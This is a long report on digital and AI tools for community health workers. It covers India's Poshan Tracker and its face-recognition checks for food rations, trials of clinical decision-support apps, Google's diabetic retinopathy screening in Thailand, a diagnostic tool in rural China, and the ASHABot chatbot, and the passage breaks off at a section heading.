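The Indian government introduced Poshan Tracker in March 2021 to replace the Common Application Software. According to Scroll.in, an order of 4 March linked Anganwadi workers' monthly payments to downloading the app and regularly entering data. The order also made each state's money and grain for nutrition schemes depend on the people recorded in the app. Workers, supervisors and state officials therefore all had a reason to want complete entries, whether or not they were accurate.

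The Ministry of Women and Child Development's *Concerns over Poshan Abhiyaan App* (2021), a reply to parliament, describes the app as giving a "360-degree view" of each centre's activities and improving the worker's job by replacing her registers. It lists a performance incentive of 500 rupees a month, about a ninth of the central honorarium, and another 200 rupees for phone credit.

At first the app was only in English. A worker in Madhya Pradesh who did not understand it had her son fill in the data, and she could not correct mistakes afterwards. In Behanbox's *Why The Digital Dream Soured Quickly For Anganwadi Workers*, a worker in West Bengal said she had paid a boy 500 rupees a month, the same amount as the full performance incentive, to do all her online work. A colleague had bought a smartphone for 13,000 rupees and spent nearly an hour a day on data entry.

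Workers in several states protested. In July 2021, thousands in Punjab and Haryana boycotted the app. On 23 August, nearly 80 workers in Mumbai packed their government phones into cartons and left them in an official's office. A union leader in Uttar Pradesh believed only about half of the workers there were using the app, and said officials had put less pressure on them since they complained. A strict rule in Udaipur also softened once enough staff resisted it.

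Reports about the quality of the data are worrying but thin. The Wire reports that supervisors in Andhra Pradesh pressed workers to fill in the app every day to show "100% statistics". An article reposted on HIFA, a health information forum, says that workers under pressure often enter fake data. Neither gives a rate of false entries. Estimating one would require reweighing a random sample of children and comparing the results with the app. Some errors came from the app itself. In 2021, it did not move children into the next age group on their birthdays, so workers had to enter them again and some children appeared twice.

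The ministry has since fixed some of these problems. The app became available in 22 languages, and the Ministry of Women and Child Development's *PM Poshan Tracker* (2024) reports that in 2023 the ministry raised the price limit for phones from 9,440 to 11,800 rupees and told states to buy better ones. Maharashtra's workers eventually won new phones for 114,974 people, according to Outlook's *Anganwadi workers in Maharashtra win protracted battle for new phones*. By May 2026 the app had 89.3 million people registered, according to IANS's *‘Poshan Tracker’ logs 8.93 crore beneficiaries, achieves nationwide coverage* (2026). That total shows that workers now have to use the app, but not that their entries are accurate.

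### Face recognition for food rations

Poshan Tracker now also uses AI, to check people's identity rather than to give clinical advice. Anganwadi centres hand out take-home rations to pregnant women, new mothers and young children. The government wants to stop workers or officials from claiming rations for people who don't exist or never receive them. The government's Press Information Bureau says that identity checks eliminate such "ghost entries". The aim is legitimate, because stolen rations leave families without food.

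Each person first enrols by having her photograph matched with the one held under Aadhaar, India's national identity number. When she later collects a ration, the worker photographs her again, and the app compares her face with the stored picture. She must also give a one-time password sent to her registered phone, according to The Week's *OTP face recognition for take-home ration to be rolled out across UP* (2025). The government piloted the system in August 2024, made it optional nationwide that December and required it from 1 July 2025.

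The face comparison can accept the wrong person, who then receives someone else's ration, or reject the right one, who then goes home without food. A stricter cut-off makes the first error less common and the second more common. BOOM's *When a face scan decides who eats and who keeps their job* describes a worker trying to avoid a rejection by telling a woman to keep her face straight, blink once and cover her head with her scarf, as in her earlier photograph.

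The official figures mostly concern enrolment. About 75% of eligible people had enrolled by August 2025, according to LatestLY's *Face capturing, e-KYC completed for 75.12 per cent of eligible beneficiaries*, and 97.87% by June 2026, according to Kashmir Life's *98.30 Per Cent e-KYC, Face Matching Achieved in Jammu Kashmir*. If the number of eligible people was still near the 47.3 million reported in late 2025, about a million had not enrolled. The percentage covers only "active" recipients, so it would rise if a worker removed a woman who had given up on enrolling from the list.

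Recipients who have enrolled can still fail a later check. If 2% of genuine recipients failed the check at each distribution, with two distributions a month and failures at random, 38% would fail at least once in a year. In practice, the same people, such as those without their own phone, would probably fail repeatedly.

Far fewer people had received food through the system than had enrolled. Deccan Herald's *2.79 crore Anganwadi kids avail benefits of take home ration scheme* gives the ministry's figure for December 2025 as 52.68%, or 27.9 million people, though 27.9 million is 59% of the 47.3 million eligible. BOOM's *AI facial recognition is denying food to pregnant women across India* reports that failed checks left thousands without food, which may well be true. The gap of 41% to 47% does not measure how many people this happened to, because some may have received rations outside the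 system, and others may not have come or may have found the centre out of stock.

The ministry could settle the question by publishing the number of people whose rations were delayed or refused. It did not provide that number when members of parliament asked, according to South First's *Poshan Tracker nearly 98% of beneficiaries verified but Centre won’t say*. Another member asked whether people without phones or internet access could still get every service. The minister answered that there were no entry barriers to registering or receiving services, but did not explain how someone without a phone would get the one-time password (Ministry of Women and Child Development, *Digital Technologies in ICDS Scheme*, 2025).

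Barriers seem to remain in a tribal district of Andhra Pradesh, where Della Lena and Crispino interviewed seven Anganwadi staff for *In Andhra’s tribal Anganwadis, digital apps are adding to workers’ burdens*. One worker often travelled up to three kilometres at her own expense to find a signal, while her helper looked after the children, cooked and cleaned. Many local people had no phone or no Aadhaar number, and some eligible women had stopped coming because the procedure so often failed. Seven interviews can't show how common these problems are across India, but the enrolment percentage may leave out the people they describe.

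One remedy is to let the worker hand over the food when a check fails and record the reason. This exemption would be much like those in Udaipur, and a worker who wanted to steal rations could report a failed check every time. Officials could guard against that by phoning or visiting a random sample of the families concerned, as the supervisors in Mali did. The calls and visits would cost money and would not catch every theft, but a genuine recipient would get her food on the day, even if her face did not match.

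## Did earlier tools that gave clinical advice improve care?

The tools described so far mostly recorded or monitored health workers' activities. Rule-based decision support also advises workers on what to do for the patient, which makes it the closest precedent for AI advice. Researchers have tested it in several large trials. Workers' practice clearly improved in some, and patients' blood pressure improved in one, but two of the largest programmes made no measurable difference to their main outcome.

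### What the systematic reviews found

The most recent systematic review is *Digital tracking, provider decision support systems, and targeted client communication* (2025), a Cochrane review of mobile tools that combine patient tracking with decision support, messages to patients, or both. The reviewers searched for studies up to November 2022 and found 18 that met their criteria, 11 of them randomised.

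Cochrane reviewers grade the certainty of each finding as high, moderate, low or very low. They lower the grade if, for example, the trials were poorly designed or had too few participants. None of the main findings in the 2025 review had high certainty.

The moderate-certainty findings mostly concern what workers did, and they show that a tool can improve some decisions and make others worse. With tools that combined all three functions, the odds that staff followed the guidelines on anaemia in pregnancy were 1.88 times as high as under usual care (95% confidence interval 1.52 to 2.32). The odds were also higher for high blood pressure and diabetes, but they were only 0.59 times as high (0.37 to 0.95) for babies who were not growing normally.

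The findings about patients were of low or very low certainty. In one trial of 6,367 pregnant women, the odds ratio for a bad pregnancy outcome was 0.99 (0.87 to 1.12). The evidence on stillbirths and infant deaths was too weak to support any conclusion. The reviewers found little or no difference in outcomes in most studies.

An earlier review, Cochrane's *Effect of decision-support tools on mobile phones on primary health care*, excluded tools that also tracked patients over time. It found eight randomised trials up to October 2020, three of them in the United States. Only two of the eight, with 185 participants in total, measured whether workers followed recommended practice, and the certainty of that evidence was very low.

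Neither review found a study that had looked for unintended consequences, so the lack of reported harm is weak evidence that these tools are safe. The reviews also combine studies of very different diseases and workers, so the individual trials are more useful for understanding why a tool did or did not help.

### Trials that found little or no effect

*The Community-Level Interventions for Pre-eclampsia (CLIP) cluster randomised trials* (von Dadelszen, Bhutta and colleagues, 2020) pooled the results of trials that tested an app for pre-eclampsia in India, Pakistan and Mozambique between 2014 and 2017. Pre-eclampsia is a complication of pregnancy that combines high blood pressure with protein in the urine or organ damage, and it can cause seizures and death. Researchers randomly assigned 44 areas, with 69,330 pregnancies, to a programme using the app or to usual care.

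At each visit, a community health worker first checked for an emergency. She then measured the woman's blood pressure and, at the first visit or whenever it was high, tested her urine for protein. The app used these results and the woman's symptoms to estimate her risk. It could advise the worker to give methyldopa tablets for very high blood pressure, inject magnesium sulfate to prevent seizures, or refer the woman to a hospital. The programme also held meetings to teach families the warning signs.

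A mother or baby died or became seriously ill in 24.4% of pregnancies in the programme areas and 21.9% in the others. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.17 (0.90 to 1.51), which rules out the 20% reduction the researchers had hoped for. The interval is wide for such a large trial because outcomes varied so much between areas, with an intracluster correlation of 0.059, about ten times what they had expected. The 62,000 pregnancies they followed gave very roughly as much information as 740 independent ones, by the usual design effect formula.

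The workers had little trouble using the app, and they measured blood pressure at 99.5% of visits. Von Dadelszen and colleagues think the workers made too few visits. Only 58% of women in the programme areas had any visits, and about 31% had one at least every four weeks. Women with eight or more visits had fewer bad outcomes than women with none (18.6% against 27.2%), but this comparison is unreliable. A woman whose baby was stillborn at 26 weeks had less time to receive eight visits, so the stillbirth may explain why she had few visits, rather than the other way round.

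The Indian trial also casts doubt on this explanation. *Community level interventions for pre-eclampsia (CLIP) in India* (Bellad, Goudar and colleagues, 2020) reports that 90% of women in the programme areas had at least one visit or clinic contact guided by the app, and half of those women had eight or more. Only 42% met the trial's target of a contact every six weeks, but coverage was much better than in the pooled trials. The trial still found no clear benefit, with a bad outcome in 16.0% of pregnancies, compared with 16.6% under usual care (odds ratio 0.92, 0.74 to 1.15).

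A more basic problem was that the app's advice applied to few women. Only about 1% of those visited qualified for methyldopa, and another 1% for magnesium sulfate. About 10% had high blood pressure of any kind. If these women were twice as likely as the others to have a bad outcome, they would account for about 18% of all bad outcomes, so even preventing all of theirs would fall short of a 20% reduction. In India, the most common serious problem for mothers was needing a blood transfusion, and more than 80% of the women had anaemia, which the app did not address.

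The app's rules also missed some women with high blood pressure because they used only the systolic pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading. This was partly so that workers without good equipment could measure it and partly to avoid overwhelming hospitals. Across the three countries, 62% of the women with high blood pressure had only the lower number raised. Bellad and colleagues doubt that this changed the result in India.

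Most women agreed to go to hospital when the app advised it. The pooled article reports the share as 82%, but its counts (864 of 1,255) give 69%. The researchers could not follow what happened to the women after they arrived. The programme gave hospital staff only a few training sessions, and the same hospitals also served the comparison areas. In the Indian districts, hospitals were short of staff, had unreliable power and sometimes ran out of magnesium sulfate.

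*SMARThealth India* (Peiris, Praveen and colleagues, 2019) tested a tool for adults at high risk of heart attack and stroke. ASHAs in 54 villages in Andhra Pradesh went from house to house with a tablet and a blood pressure monitor. The tablet calculated each person's risk, and the ASHA referred those at high risk to the doctor at the primary health centre, who received advice on what to prescribe. The ASHA's tablet later showed which patients needed another visit, and recorded phone messages reminded patients to take their medicine.

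In this stepped-wedge trial, all 18 health centres eventually got the tool, in random order. None had it for the first six months, and six started using it in each of the next three six-month periods. Separate survey teams had already identified 11,484 high-risk adults, and they measured a different random sample of this group in each period, 8,642 people in all.

In the periods with the tool, 41.2% of people met the target of a systolic pressure below 140, and 39.2% met it in the periods without the tool (adjusted odds ratio 1.01, 0.76 to 1.35). Only about 18% had met it in the first survey, so without a comparison group, the tool would have appeared to more than double the share. Much of that rise was probably regression to the mean, because people selected for a high reading on one day tend to have a lower one the next time.

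The same instability meant that many of the people in the evaluation never received the intervention. When ASHAs measured the survey teams' high-risk group 6 to 18 months later, they classed only 37% of it as high risk. They also classed as high risk 4,139 people whom the survey teams had not, but the result did not include these people's blood pressure. If the tool had raised the share meeting the target by 10 percentage points among the 37%, the average gain across the whole group would have been less than 4 points, whereas the researchers had designed the trial to detect a gain of 6.

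Among people whom both teams classed as high risk, 42.1% met the target with the tool and 39.0% without it. The odds ratio was 1.18 (0.97 to 1.44), which is compatible with a slight loss or a gain of up to about 9 percentage points. More of these patients took blood pressure drugs with the tool (54.3%) than without it (47.9%). The tool may well have helped them a little, but the result is too uncertain to confirm it.

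Peiris and colleagues suggest two other reasons for the result. Blood pressure fell during a severe heatwave, as it usually does in hot weather, when most health centres did not yet have the tool. This may have made usual care look better, though the tool still showed no clear benefit in the high-risk subgroup after adjusting for temperature and humidity. The state had also expanded a mobile service that gave villagers free medicines, which may have improved treatment everywhere.

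ASHAs could not prescribe, so a patient had to see a doctor, be recommended a drug and take it before the advice could lower her blood pressure. Doctors saw 70% of the people whom ASHAs classed as high risk, and recommended drugs to 89% of those they saw. At the first follow-up visit, 25% of patients were not taking any of the drugs recommended to them. Multiplying the shares who completed each step suggests that fewer than half of the high-risk patients completed all three. Cost, travel and shortages could all have contributed, but the trial did not measure how much each mattered.

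The 2025 Cochrane review *Digital tracking, provider decision support systems, and targeted client communication* reports a more favourable result, an odds ratio of 0.58 for new heart attacks, strokes and similar events in a trial of 8,642 high-risk adults. This figure should be treated with caution, partly because the reviewers rated the finding as low certainty. SMARThealth India also had exactly 8,642 high-risk adults, and Peiris and colleagues found no significant difference in such events in that trial.

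SMARThealth appears to have done better in Indonesia. *Rationale, Design, and Intervention Development of a Mobile Health–Led Primary Care Program* cites a study of eight villages in East Java that linked the tool to an 8.3-point fall in blood pressure (6.6 to 10.1). The district government then adopted SMARThealth for more than 390 villages. Eight villages are too few to rule out other local differences as the cause, but the contrast suggests that a tool's effect depends heavily on where people use it.

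### Trials that found an improvement

*Lay community health worker-led care with mobile decision support for uncontrolled hypertension* (2026) describes a cluster-randomised trial of 547 adults with high blood pressure in 103 rural villages in Lesotho. In about half of the villages, lay workers prescribed a pill that combined two common drugs, amlodipine and hydrochlorothiazide, and adjusted the dose with advice from a mobile tool. In the other villages, patients went to a health facility for standard care.

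After 12 months, 58% of the workers' patients had blood pressure below 140/90, compared with 48% of those referred to a facility. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.52 (1.01 to 2.29), and there were no relevant differences in safety. The interval only just excludes no effect, so the true benefit could be much smaller than the observed 10 percentage points.

The trial is good evidence that lay workers can manage this treatment safely with the tool, but it does not show how much the tool contributed. The tool was only one difference between the two groups. Patients in the first group also got their treatment in the village from someone who lived there. A worker with the same pills and a printed card of instructions might have done as well.

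The trial of ImTeCHO in the Indian state of Gujarat had a clearer result, though for a less ambitious outcome. *mHealth intervention “ImTeCHO” to improve delivery of maternal, neonatal, and child care* (Modi, Dholakia and colleagues, 2019) reports the trial, which randomly assigned 22 primary health centres, with 561 ASHAs, to the tool or to usual care for a year. The phone app scheduled each ASHA's home visits and had short videos for her to show families. After she filled in a checklist at each visit, the app showed a probable diagnosis and a treatment plan, including drug doses.

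The researchers surveyed 6,493 mothers afterwards. The effects below are in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Outcome | Without ImTeCHO | With ImTeCHO | Adjusted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two home visits in the baby's first week | 22.9% | 32.4% | +10.2 (6.4 to 14.0) |
| ASHA examined the newborn adequately | 20.2% | 34.1% | +14.8 (10.6 to 19.1) |
| Baby had only breast milk until nearly six months | 45.1% | 57.4% | +13.4 (8.9 to 17.9) |
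| Baby had all three doses of the pentavalent vaccine | 73.6% | 73.0% | +1.1 (−2.7 to 4.9) |
| Mother with a serious complication after birth saw qualified staff | 53.2% | 41.2% | −12.8 (−23.4 to −2.0) |

The areas with the tool were already ahead on home visits before the trial, and allowing for that reduces the first effect to 6.6 points. That is still a useful gain, although two thirds of newborns did not get both visits. The tool made no clear difference to vaccination, hospital births or full antenatal care, all of which depended on other staff. India's Common Application Software had a similar pattern, with more home visits but no increase in food rations.

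The last row of the table is worrying. Mothers in the ImTeCHO areas were more likely to ask the ASHA for help with a complication after birth, but those with serious complications were less likely to see qualified staff. Some may have relied on the ASHA instead. The difference could also be due to chance, since the researchers compared dozens of outcomes, or to access to care, since only 7 of the 11 health centres with the tool could deliver babies, compared with all 11 of the others.

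There were 233 infant deaths among 4,171 live births with the tool, and 236 among 4,059 without it. The trial was too small to show whether the tool saved lives. Even without allowing for clustering, the results are compatible with anything from about 12 fewer deaths per 1,000 births to 8 more.

ImTeCHO's clinical advice may not have caused much of the improvement. The clearest gains were in visits, examinations and counselling, which reminders, checklists and videos could produce without any diagnosis. The share of families who asked the ASHA for help when a child had pneumonia or fever barely changed.

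The largest effect came from Rwanda, where nurses used ePOCT+ to treat sick children. *Effectiveness of a digital clinical decision support algorithm for guiding antibiotic prescribing* (Kulinkina, Rwandarwacu and colleagues, 2026) covered 32 health centres and 47,822 consultations. The tool guided the nurse through the child's history and examination, then proposed diagnoses and treatments, which she could reject. It also recommended tests that these health centres did not normally offer children, including one for C-reactive protein, which rises with inflammation and can help a nurse decide whether an antibiotic is likely to be useful.

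Nurses prescribed antibiotics in 70.5% of consultations under usual care and 24.5% of those in which they completed the tool. This comparison overstates the tool's effect because nurses completed it in only about 70% of cases, and they may have skipped the more difficult ones. When the researchers included every consultation, the reduction was still very large, at 36.7 percentage points (31.3 to 42.1). Prescribing stayed low for the ten months of the study.

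Fewer antibiotics are an improvement only if sick children still recover. The researchers telephoned families about a week later to ask how the children were. They had decided in advance to accept the tool if it increased the risk of treatment failure by less than 30%. The estimated increase was 7%, with an interval from a 3% decrease to an 18% increase, so the tool met this standard.

However, children at the health centres with the tool were about twice as likely to be admitted to hospital. Kulinkina and colleagues suspect that these children were already sicker, because admissions did not rise when the comparison centres later adopted the tool. This is plausible, but the researchers had not assigned the centres at random, so differences between the groups are harder to dismiss. A ministry introducing the tool should monitor admissions.

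Randomised evidence from elsewhere supports the effect on prescribing. *The impact of interventions to modify antibiotic use in children* (Hardman, Chareka and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 23 studies. In Tanzania, electronic algorithms and additional rapid tests reduced antibiotic prescribing for sick children at primary care clinics. In Uganda, the share of children with fever and a cough who were given antibiotics fell from 91.8% to 70.8% after community health workers in 15 villages began using an algorithm with a C-reactive protein test.

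The test alone seems to do less. In a trial in Thailand and Myanmar, clinics that used it without a full algorithm prescribed slightly fewer antibiotics, but the differences could have been due to chance. Those clinics also prescribed far fewer antibiotics to begin with, so they had less room to improve. A trial in Ghana, included in the review, combined tests, an algorithm and training, and reduced antibiotic prescribing by only 11%. Similar packages can therefore have quite different effects in different places.

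### What separates the two groups

The main results cannot be ranked by size because they measure different outcomes. An odds ratio above 1 favours the tool for the two blood pressure outcomes, whereas a ratio below 1 would favour it in CLIP.

| Trial | Main outcome | Usual care | With the tool | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, three countries | Death or serious illness of mother or baby | 21.9% | 24.4% | Odds ratio 1.17 (0.90 to 1.51) |
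| SMARThealth India | Systolic pressure below 140 | 39.2% | 41.2% | Odds ratio 1.01 (0.76 to 1.35) |
| Lesotho | Blood pressure below 140/90 | 48% | 58% | Odds ratio 1.52 (1.01 to 2.29) |
| ImTeCHO, Gujarat | Two home visits in the first week | 22.9% | 32.4% | +10.2 points (6.4 to 14.0) |
| ePOCT+, Rwanda (completed consultations) | Antibiotic prescribed | 70.5% | 24.5% | −46.0 points (−52.5 to −39.5) |

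The clearest difference between the trials is whether the worker could act on the advice. Lesotho's lay workers could start and adjust treatment, and Rwanda's nurses decided whether to prescribe an antibiotic. ASHAs using ImTeCHO could make more home visits on their own, but the tool had no clear effect on services that other staff provided. In SMARThealth India, the ASHA had to send the patient to a doctor. CLIP fits this pattern less well. Its workers could give the two drugs in some places, though in India ASHAs had to take the woman to a health centre. Hardly any women needed the drugs, so the authority to give them was of little use.

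Supplies also mattered, though the evidence is patchier. Kulinkina and colleagues' project provided the extra tests and the gloves and lancets they required. Lesotho's workers used a single combination pill, which is easier to stock than several drugs. Magnesium sulfate shortages were a known problem around the Indian CLIP trial. In SMARThealth India, drug shortages are only one possible reason why patients went without medicine. ImTeCHO improved visits even though ASHAs reported supplies out of stock 11% of the time, because a visit does not require a drug. The Rwandan tool had a similar advantage because withholding an antibiotic requires no stock.

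Having a narrow task does not explain why some tools had an effect and others showed none. Of the tools that had an effect, the Lesotho tool dealt with one condition and one pill, while ePOCT+ covered most of the acute illnesses that bring children to a clinic, from newborns to 14-year-olds. Both tools that showed no effect were narrow, one for high blood pressure in pregnancy and the other for the risk of heart disease and stroke. Narrow rules are easier to teach and check, but they do not cover other health problems that could harm the patient.

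Good supervision does not explain it either. In Rwanda, the project team reviewed each health centre's prescribing figures with its staff. ImTeCHO had one facilitator for every 50 ASHAs, a telephone helpline and small extra payments. But SMARThealth India also paid its ASHAs extra, and supervisors visited each of them two or three times a month at first, then monthly. This support probably helped the ASHAs screen 86% of the adults in their villages, but it could not make patients take their medicine. In the ImTeCHO trial, the doctors and other staff, whom the ASHAs did not control, used their part of the system much less than the ASHAs did, with doctors logging in on only 24% of days.

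The choice of main outcome may explain which trials succeeded as much as any of these conditions does. ImTeCHO and ePOCT+ count as successes because they changed what workers did. If ImTeCHO's main outcome had been infant deaths, it would have been another trial with no clear effect. CLIP would look successful if its main outcome had been whether workers could measure blood pressure and follow the app. Only the Lesotho trial improved a measure of patients' health as its main outcome. That measure was blood pressure, and lowering it matters mainly because it should prevent strokes and heart attacks later.

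This comparison was made after the results were known, and it spans different diseases, countries and kinds of worker. With only five programmes and at least four possible explanations, at least one explanation was likely to seem to fit by chance. Lesotho and SMARThealth India are the most similar pair, since both aimed to lower adults' blood pressure, but they also differed in how they selected patients and what usual care provided.

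A trial could test the most promising explanation by randomly assigning villages to four groups. Workers in two groups would be allowed to prescribe, and workers in the other two would have to refer patients. In each pair, one group would use the digital tool and the other a printed guideline. All four groups would have the same drug supply and supervision. If patients did better where workers could prescribe, and did as well with the printed guideline as with the tool, a ministry would gain more from changing the prescribing rules than from buying the software.

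## What happened when AI tools reached rural clinics and community workers?

Field studies of AI tools found many of the obstacles that had held back older tools, such as slow connections, heavy patient loads and drugs that a clinic did not stock. They also found new problems. For example, an eye-screening system could reject a nurse's photograph, and some users of a chatbot stopped checking its answers. Most of these studies observed or interviewed no more than a few dozen people. Such studies can show why workers ignored a tool or came to trust it, but not whether patients did better.

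### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy, and eventually cause blindness. The condition is treatable, so Thai clinics screen for it by photographing patients' eyes. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how screening worked before AI. Nurses emailed normal-looking photographs to an eye specialist in batches covering several weeks, and the specialist typically replied one to two weeks later. Most nurses felt able to recognise an abnormal retina but did not know how to judge the severity of the damage.

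Google had developed an image classifier to grade the photographs. According to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*, it was 90% accurate in the laboratory and could give a result in 10 minutes, while the existing system could take up to 10 weeks. Google's researchers tested it at 11 clinics in two provinces, with patients who had agreed to take part. They visited the clinics regularly over eight months.

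The designers trained the classifier on high-quality scans and set it to reject poor ones, because a blur or dark patch can hide damage. But nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. The system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). The share of patients affected may have been higher, since each patient has two eyes and either image could be rejected.

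At first, the study's rules required everyone with a rejected photograph to see a specialist. These patients had to go to another clinic on another day, even if the nurse had seen nothing wrong. Some nurses lost time retaking or editing pictures. The clinics also had to send each photograph over the internet for processing. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. but that the clinic had screened only 10 in the first two hours.

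Slow uploads had also been a problem in Ethiopia, where health workers took their tablets to a hotel to find Wi-Fi. The rejections were a newer problem. A simple rule-based tool usually accepts any plausible number the worker types, even a wrong one. Google's system checked the quality of what it received, which is safer, but each rejection gave the nurse more work and, under the original rules, meant the patient had to travel. Setting the quality threshold therefore involves much the same trade-off as setting the cut-off for disease.

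During the study, the researchers changed the rules so that specialists reviewed rejected photographs alongside the patient's records before deciding whether she needed to travel (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This reduced unnecessary journeys without any change to the software, but it gave some work back to the specialists the system was supposed to relieve.

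When the photographs were good enough, nurses could identify a positive case immediately and refer the patient sooner. Some also hoped to learn from the system's grades, or to use them as evidence when doctors dismissed the nurses' readings ("They don't believe us," one nurse said).

Okolo (2020), in *AI in the "Real World"*, argues that Google should have involved nurses and patients before introducing the system, and that doing so would have prevented these problems. This criticism is partly fair, because taking a few photographs in each clinic and trying to upload them would have revealed the poor light and slow connections without sending any patient on a needless journey. But Google published the problems, and it found them in a supervised study before wider use, which is a good reason to run such a study.

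*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* later tested the system during ordinary screening at nine primary care sites in Thailand, against retina specialists who graded the same patients. About 21 of every 100 people the system flagged did not have the disease, compared with 24 of every 100 flagged by the specialists. A commentary, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, pointed out that the study left important questions about care unanswered, including whether patients who get an immediate result are more likely to go to their referral appointment.

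Google has since licensed the model to partners in India and Thailand, and reported that the model had supported more than 600,000 screenings worldwide. Google's country director for Thailand announced a plan for about a million more there over ten years, free to patients, in *Google and Perceptra partner for 1 million AI screenings* (2025). Thailand has about 6 million people with diabetes, so 100,000 screenings a year would cover about one in 60 of them. The number of screenings doesn't show how many photographs the system rejected or how many patients reached a specialist. MobiHealthNews' *Google licenses AI diabetic retinopathy model to partners in India, Thailand* reports that Google was working with the Thai health ministry on research into implementation and cost-effectiveness, which could help answer those questions.

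### "Brilliant Doctor" in rural China

In early 2019, all 18 basic clinics in Pinggu, a rural part of Beijing, received a diagnostic tool called Brilliant Doctor. About six months later, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021) spent ten days observing work at six of the clinics and interviewed 22 clinicians for *"Brilliant AI Doctor" in Rural China*. The clinicians were physicians, surgeons and practitioners of traditional Chinese medicine. They had more training than the frontline workers in most of the other studies, but their clinics had many of the same limitations.

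The tool appeared in a window beside the patient's electronic record. It suggested three diagnoses with a probability for each, then tests and treatments. A doctor could type notes as usual and let the tool read them, or click through about 50 questions. The questions followed the order of a textbook consultation and took at least 10 minutes.

A doctor in these clinics typically saw 75 patients a day. At 10 minutes each, that would take 12.5 hours. Doctors instead spent two to four minutes on each patient, asking questions, typing and reaching a diagnosis all at once while other patients crowded into the room. They rarely used the tool and hardly ever clicked through its questions.

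About 80% of patients came for a repeat prescription or the referral they needed to attend a larger hospital. They needed a completed record but not a detailed diagnosis, and the doctors already had templates for these records. For many of the remaining patients, the tool recommended tests and drugs that the clinic could not provide. One doctor described an older man who was short of breath and needed a CT scan. The tool could recommend the scan, but the doctor had to refer him elsewhere for it. Regulations also prevented the clinics from diagnosing certain conditions. A doctor who suspected hypertension could record only high blood pressure that needed further examination, regardless of how likely the tool rated the diagnosis.

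These problems closely resemble those of the older systems. The designers assumed a longer consultation, a better-equipped clinic and a connection to the pharmacy's stock list, none of which existed. Doctors kept handwritten lists of the drugs available that week. Most doctors had received very little training. They also objected that the tool seemed "designed to replace doctors", much as medical staff had feared automation with the earlier British colonoscopy system.

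The tool's probabilities created a less familiar problem. Doctors could not see how it had weighed the symptoms to reach a precise-looking figure, such as a 54.44% chance of a heart attack. They were also unsure why it forbade some drugs and only advised caution with others. When a doctor doubted a recommendation, she had no written rule to trace it back to, so she had to work through the case again herself, which took time she didn't have.

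Doctors liked some parts of the tool much better. They looked up unfamiliar drugs in its search engine, read about similar cases from leading hospitals, and valued its warnings about drug interactions and allergies. Some used its suggestions to check a diagnosis they had already made. In all of these uses, doctors decided for themselves when they needed help. But the drug information was not always right. One doctor found that the tool gave the dose of a prostate drug as one pill a day, while the package listed one to two.

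The study has no usage logs, and 12 of the 18 clinics did not take part, so "rarely" is the best available estimate of how often the system was used. Baidu, a Chinese technology company, acquired Brilliant Doctor shortly after the fieldwork. Wang and colleagues suggested that a later version might fill in the record from audio of the consultation. That would address the typing problem but not the lack of a CT scanner.

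### How ASHAs understand AI

ASHAs, India's village health activists, have much less medical training than the Chinese doctors, so they are less able to recognise bad advice. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026) summarise three earlier studies of how ASHAs respond to AI. In one, from before LLMs, Okolo and colleagues found that ASHAs knew little about AI, were fairly open to using it, and often treated its output as infallible.

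In the next study, the researchers added simple visual explanations to an AI system's diagnostic predictions to show workers why it had reached them. Many ASHAs misread the explanations. A misunderstood explanation may be worse than none if it makes a worker more confident in a wrong answer.

In the third study, ASHAs judged chatbot messages about hypothetical cases. They preferred messages written as stories to plain information, but in the more ambiguous cases the stories led them to rely on the chatbot uncritically. Choosing the format they preferred could therefore make the tool less safe.

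Letting workers experiment is more promising. *ASHABot* (Ramjee, Meena et al., 2024) cites a tool that let ASHAs predict what an AI system would do and then compare the prediction with its actual behaviour. This reduced over-reliance, but it takes more time than the short demonstration new users usually get.

### A chatbot with nurses behind it

ASHABot answers ASHAs' questions on WhatsApp, in Hindi, by text or voice. Microsoft Research built it with Khushi Baby, an Indian health charity. For each question, the software searches a library of government guidelines and training manuals that doctors have checked. GPT-4, an LLM from OpenAI, then writes an answer from the passages the search finds.

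If the library does not contain the answer, the chatbot replies "I don't know" and forwards the question to several auxiliary nurse-midwives, who supervise ASHAs. Once at least three have sent relevant replies, the software combines them and returns the most common answer. Doctors on the research team can then approve this answer for the library.

Ramjee and colleagues tested the system with 20 ASHAs and 15 nurses in Salumbar, a rural district of Rajasthan, for 107 days between May and August 2024. The logs show that the nurses resolved few of the forwarded questions.

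| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Messages from ASHAs | 1,761 |
| Messages that the software classed as clinical questions | 1,612 |
| Clinical questions answered "I don't know" and forwarded | 264 |
| Requests for help sent to nurses | 6,915 |
| Requests that nurses accepted | 1,491 |
| Messages that nurses sent in reply | 788 |
| Questions on which the nurses reached a consensus | 19 |

The ASHAs sent a message on most days, on average, but use was very uneven. Two sent none, and one sent 555, nearly a third of the total. The total also overstates how often ASHAs had questions of their own, because 1,040 of the messages were taps on follow-up questions that the chatbot had suggested. ASHAs spoke or typed the other 721 themselves, an average of about one every three days for each ASHA. The taps still had some value, because ASHAs found it hard to think of follow-up questions and learned from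 the answers.

The questions covered pregnancy, childcare, family planning and many other subjects. ASHAs asked how to care for a two-kilogram baby and why a contraceptive injection stops a woman's periods. Others asked about acid indigestion, government schemes and a quarrel between a husband and wife. More than a third of the messages came between 5 and 9 a.m., before most home visits, so ASHAs were often preparing or studying rather than seeking advice with a patient present. In Ethiopia, by contrast, workers often entered data in the evening, after their visits, when the app's advice came too late.

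ASHAs also valued being able to ask basic questions without being scolded. One ASHA could not talk openly to a male doctor about vaginal discharge but could ask the chatbot. The ASHAs had some reason to be cautious with the nurses, one of whom complained about "silly questions" from ASHAs with years of experience.

But the chatbot was less private than some users thought. The researchers and Khushi Baby's staff monitored the questions, though the researchers did not show conversations to supervisors. Some ASHAs expected this because Khushi Baby had monitored how they used its data-collection apps, and that experience limited what they were willing to ask. One typed a question about menstruation but deleted it because she thought the male field worker who had introduced the chatbot was writing the replies. Another avoided asking about domestic violence in case someone traced the question to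 her.

### Why the nurses did not answer

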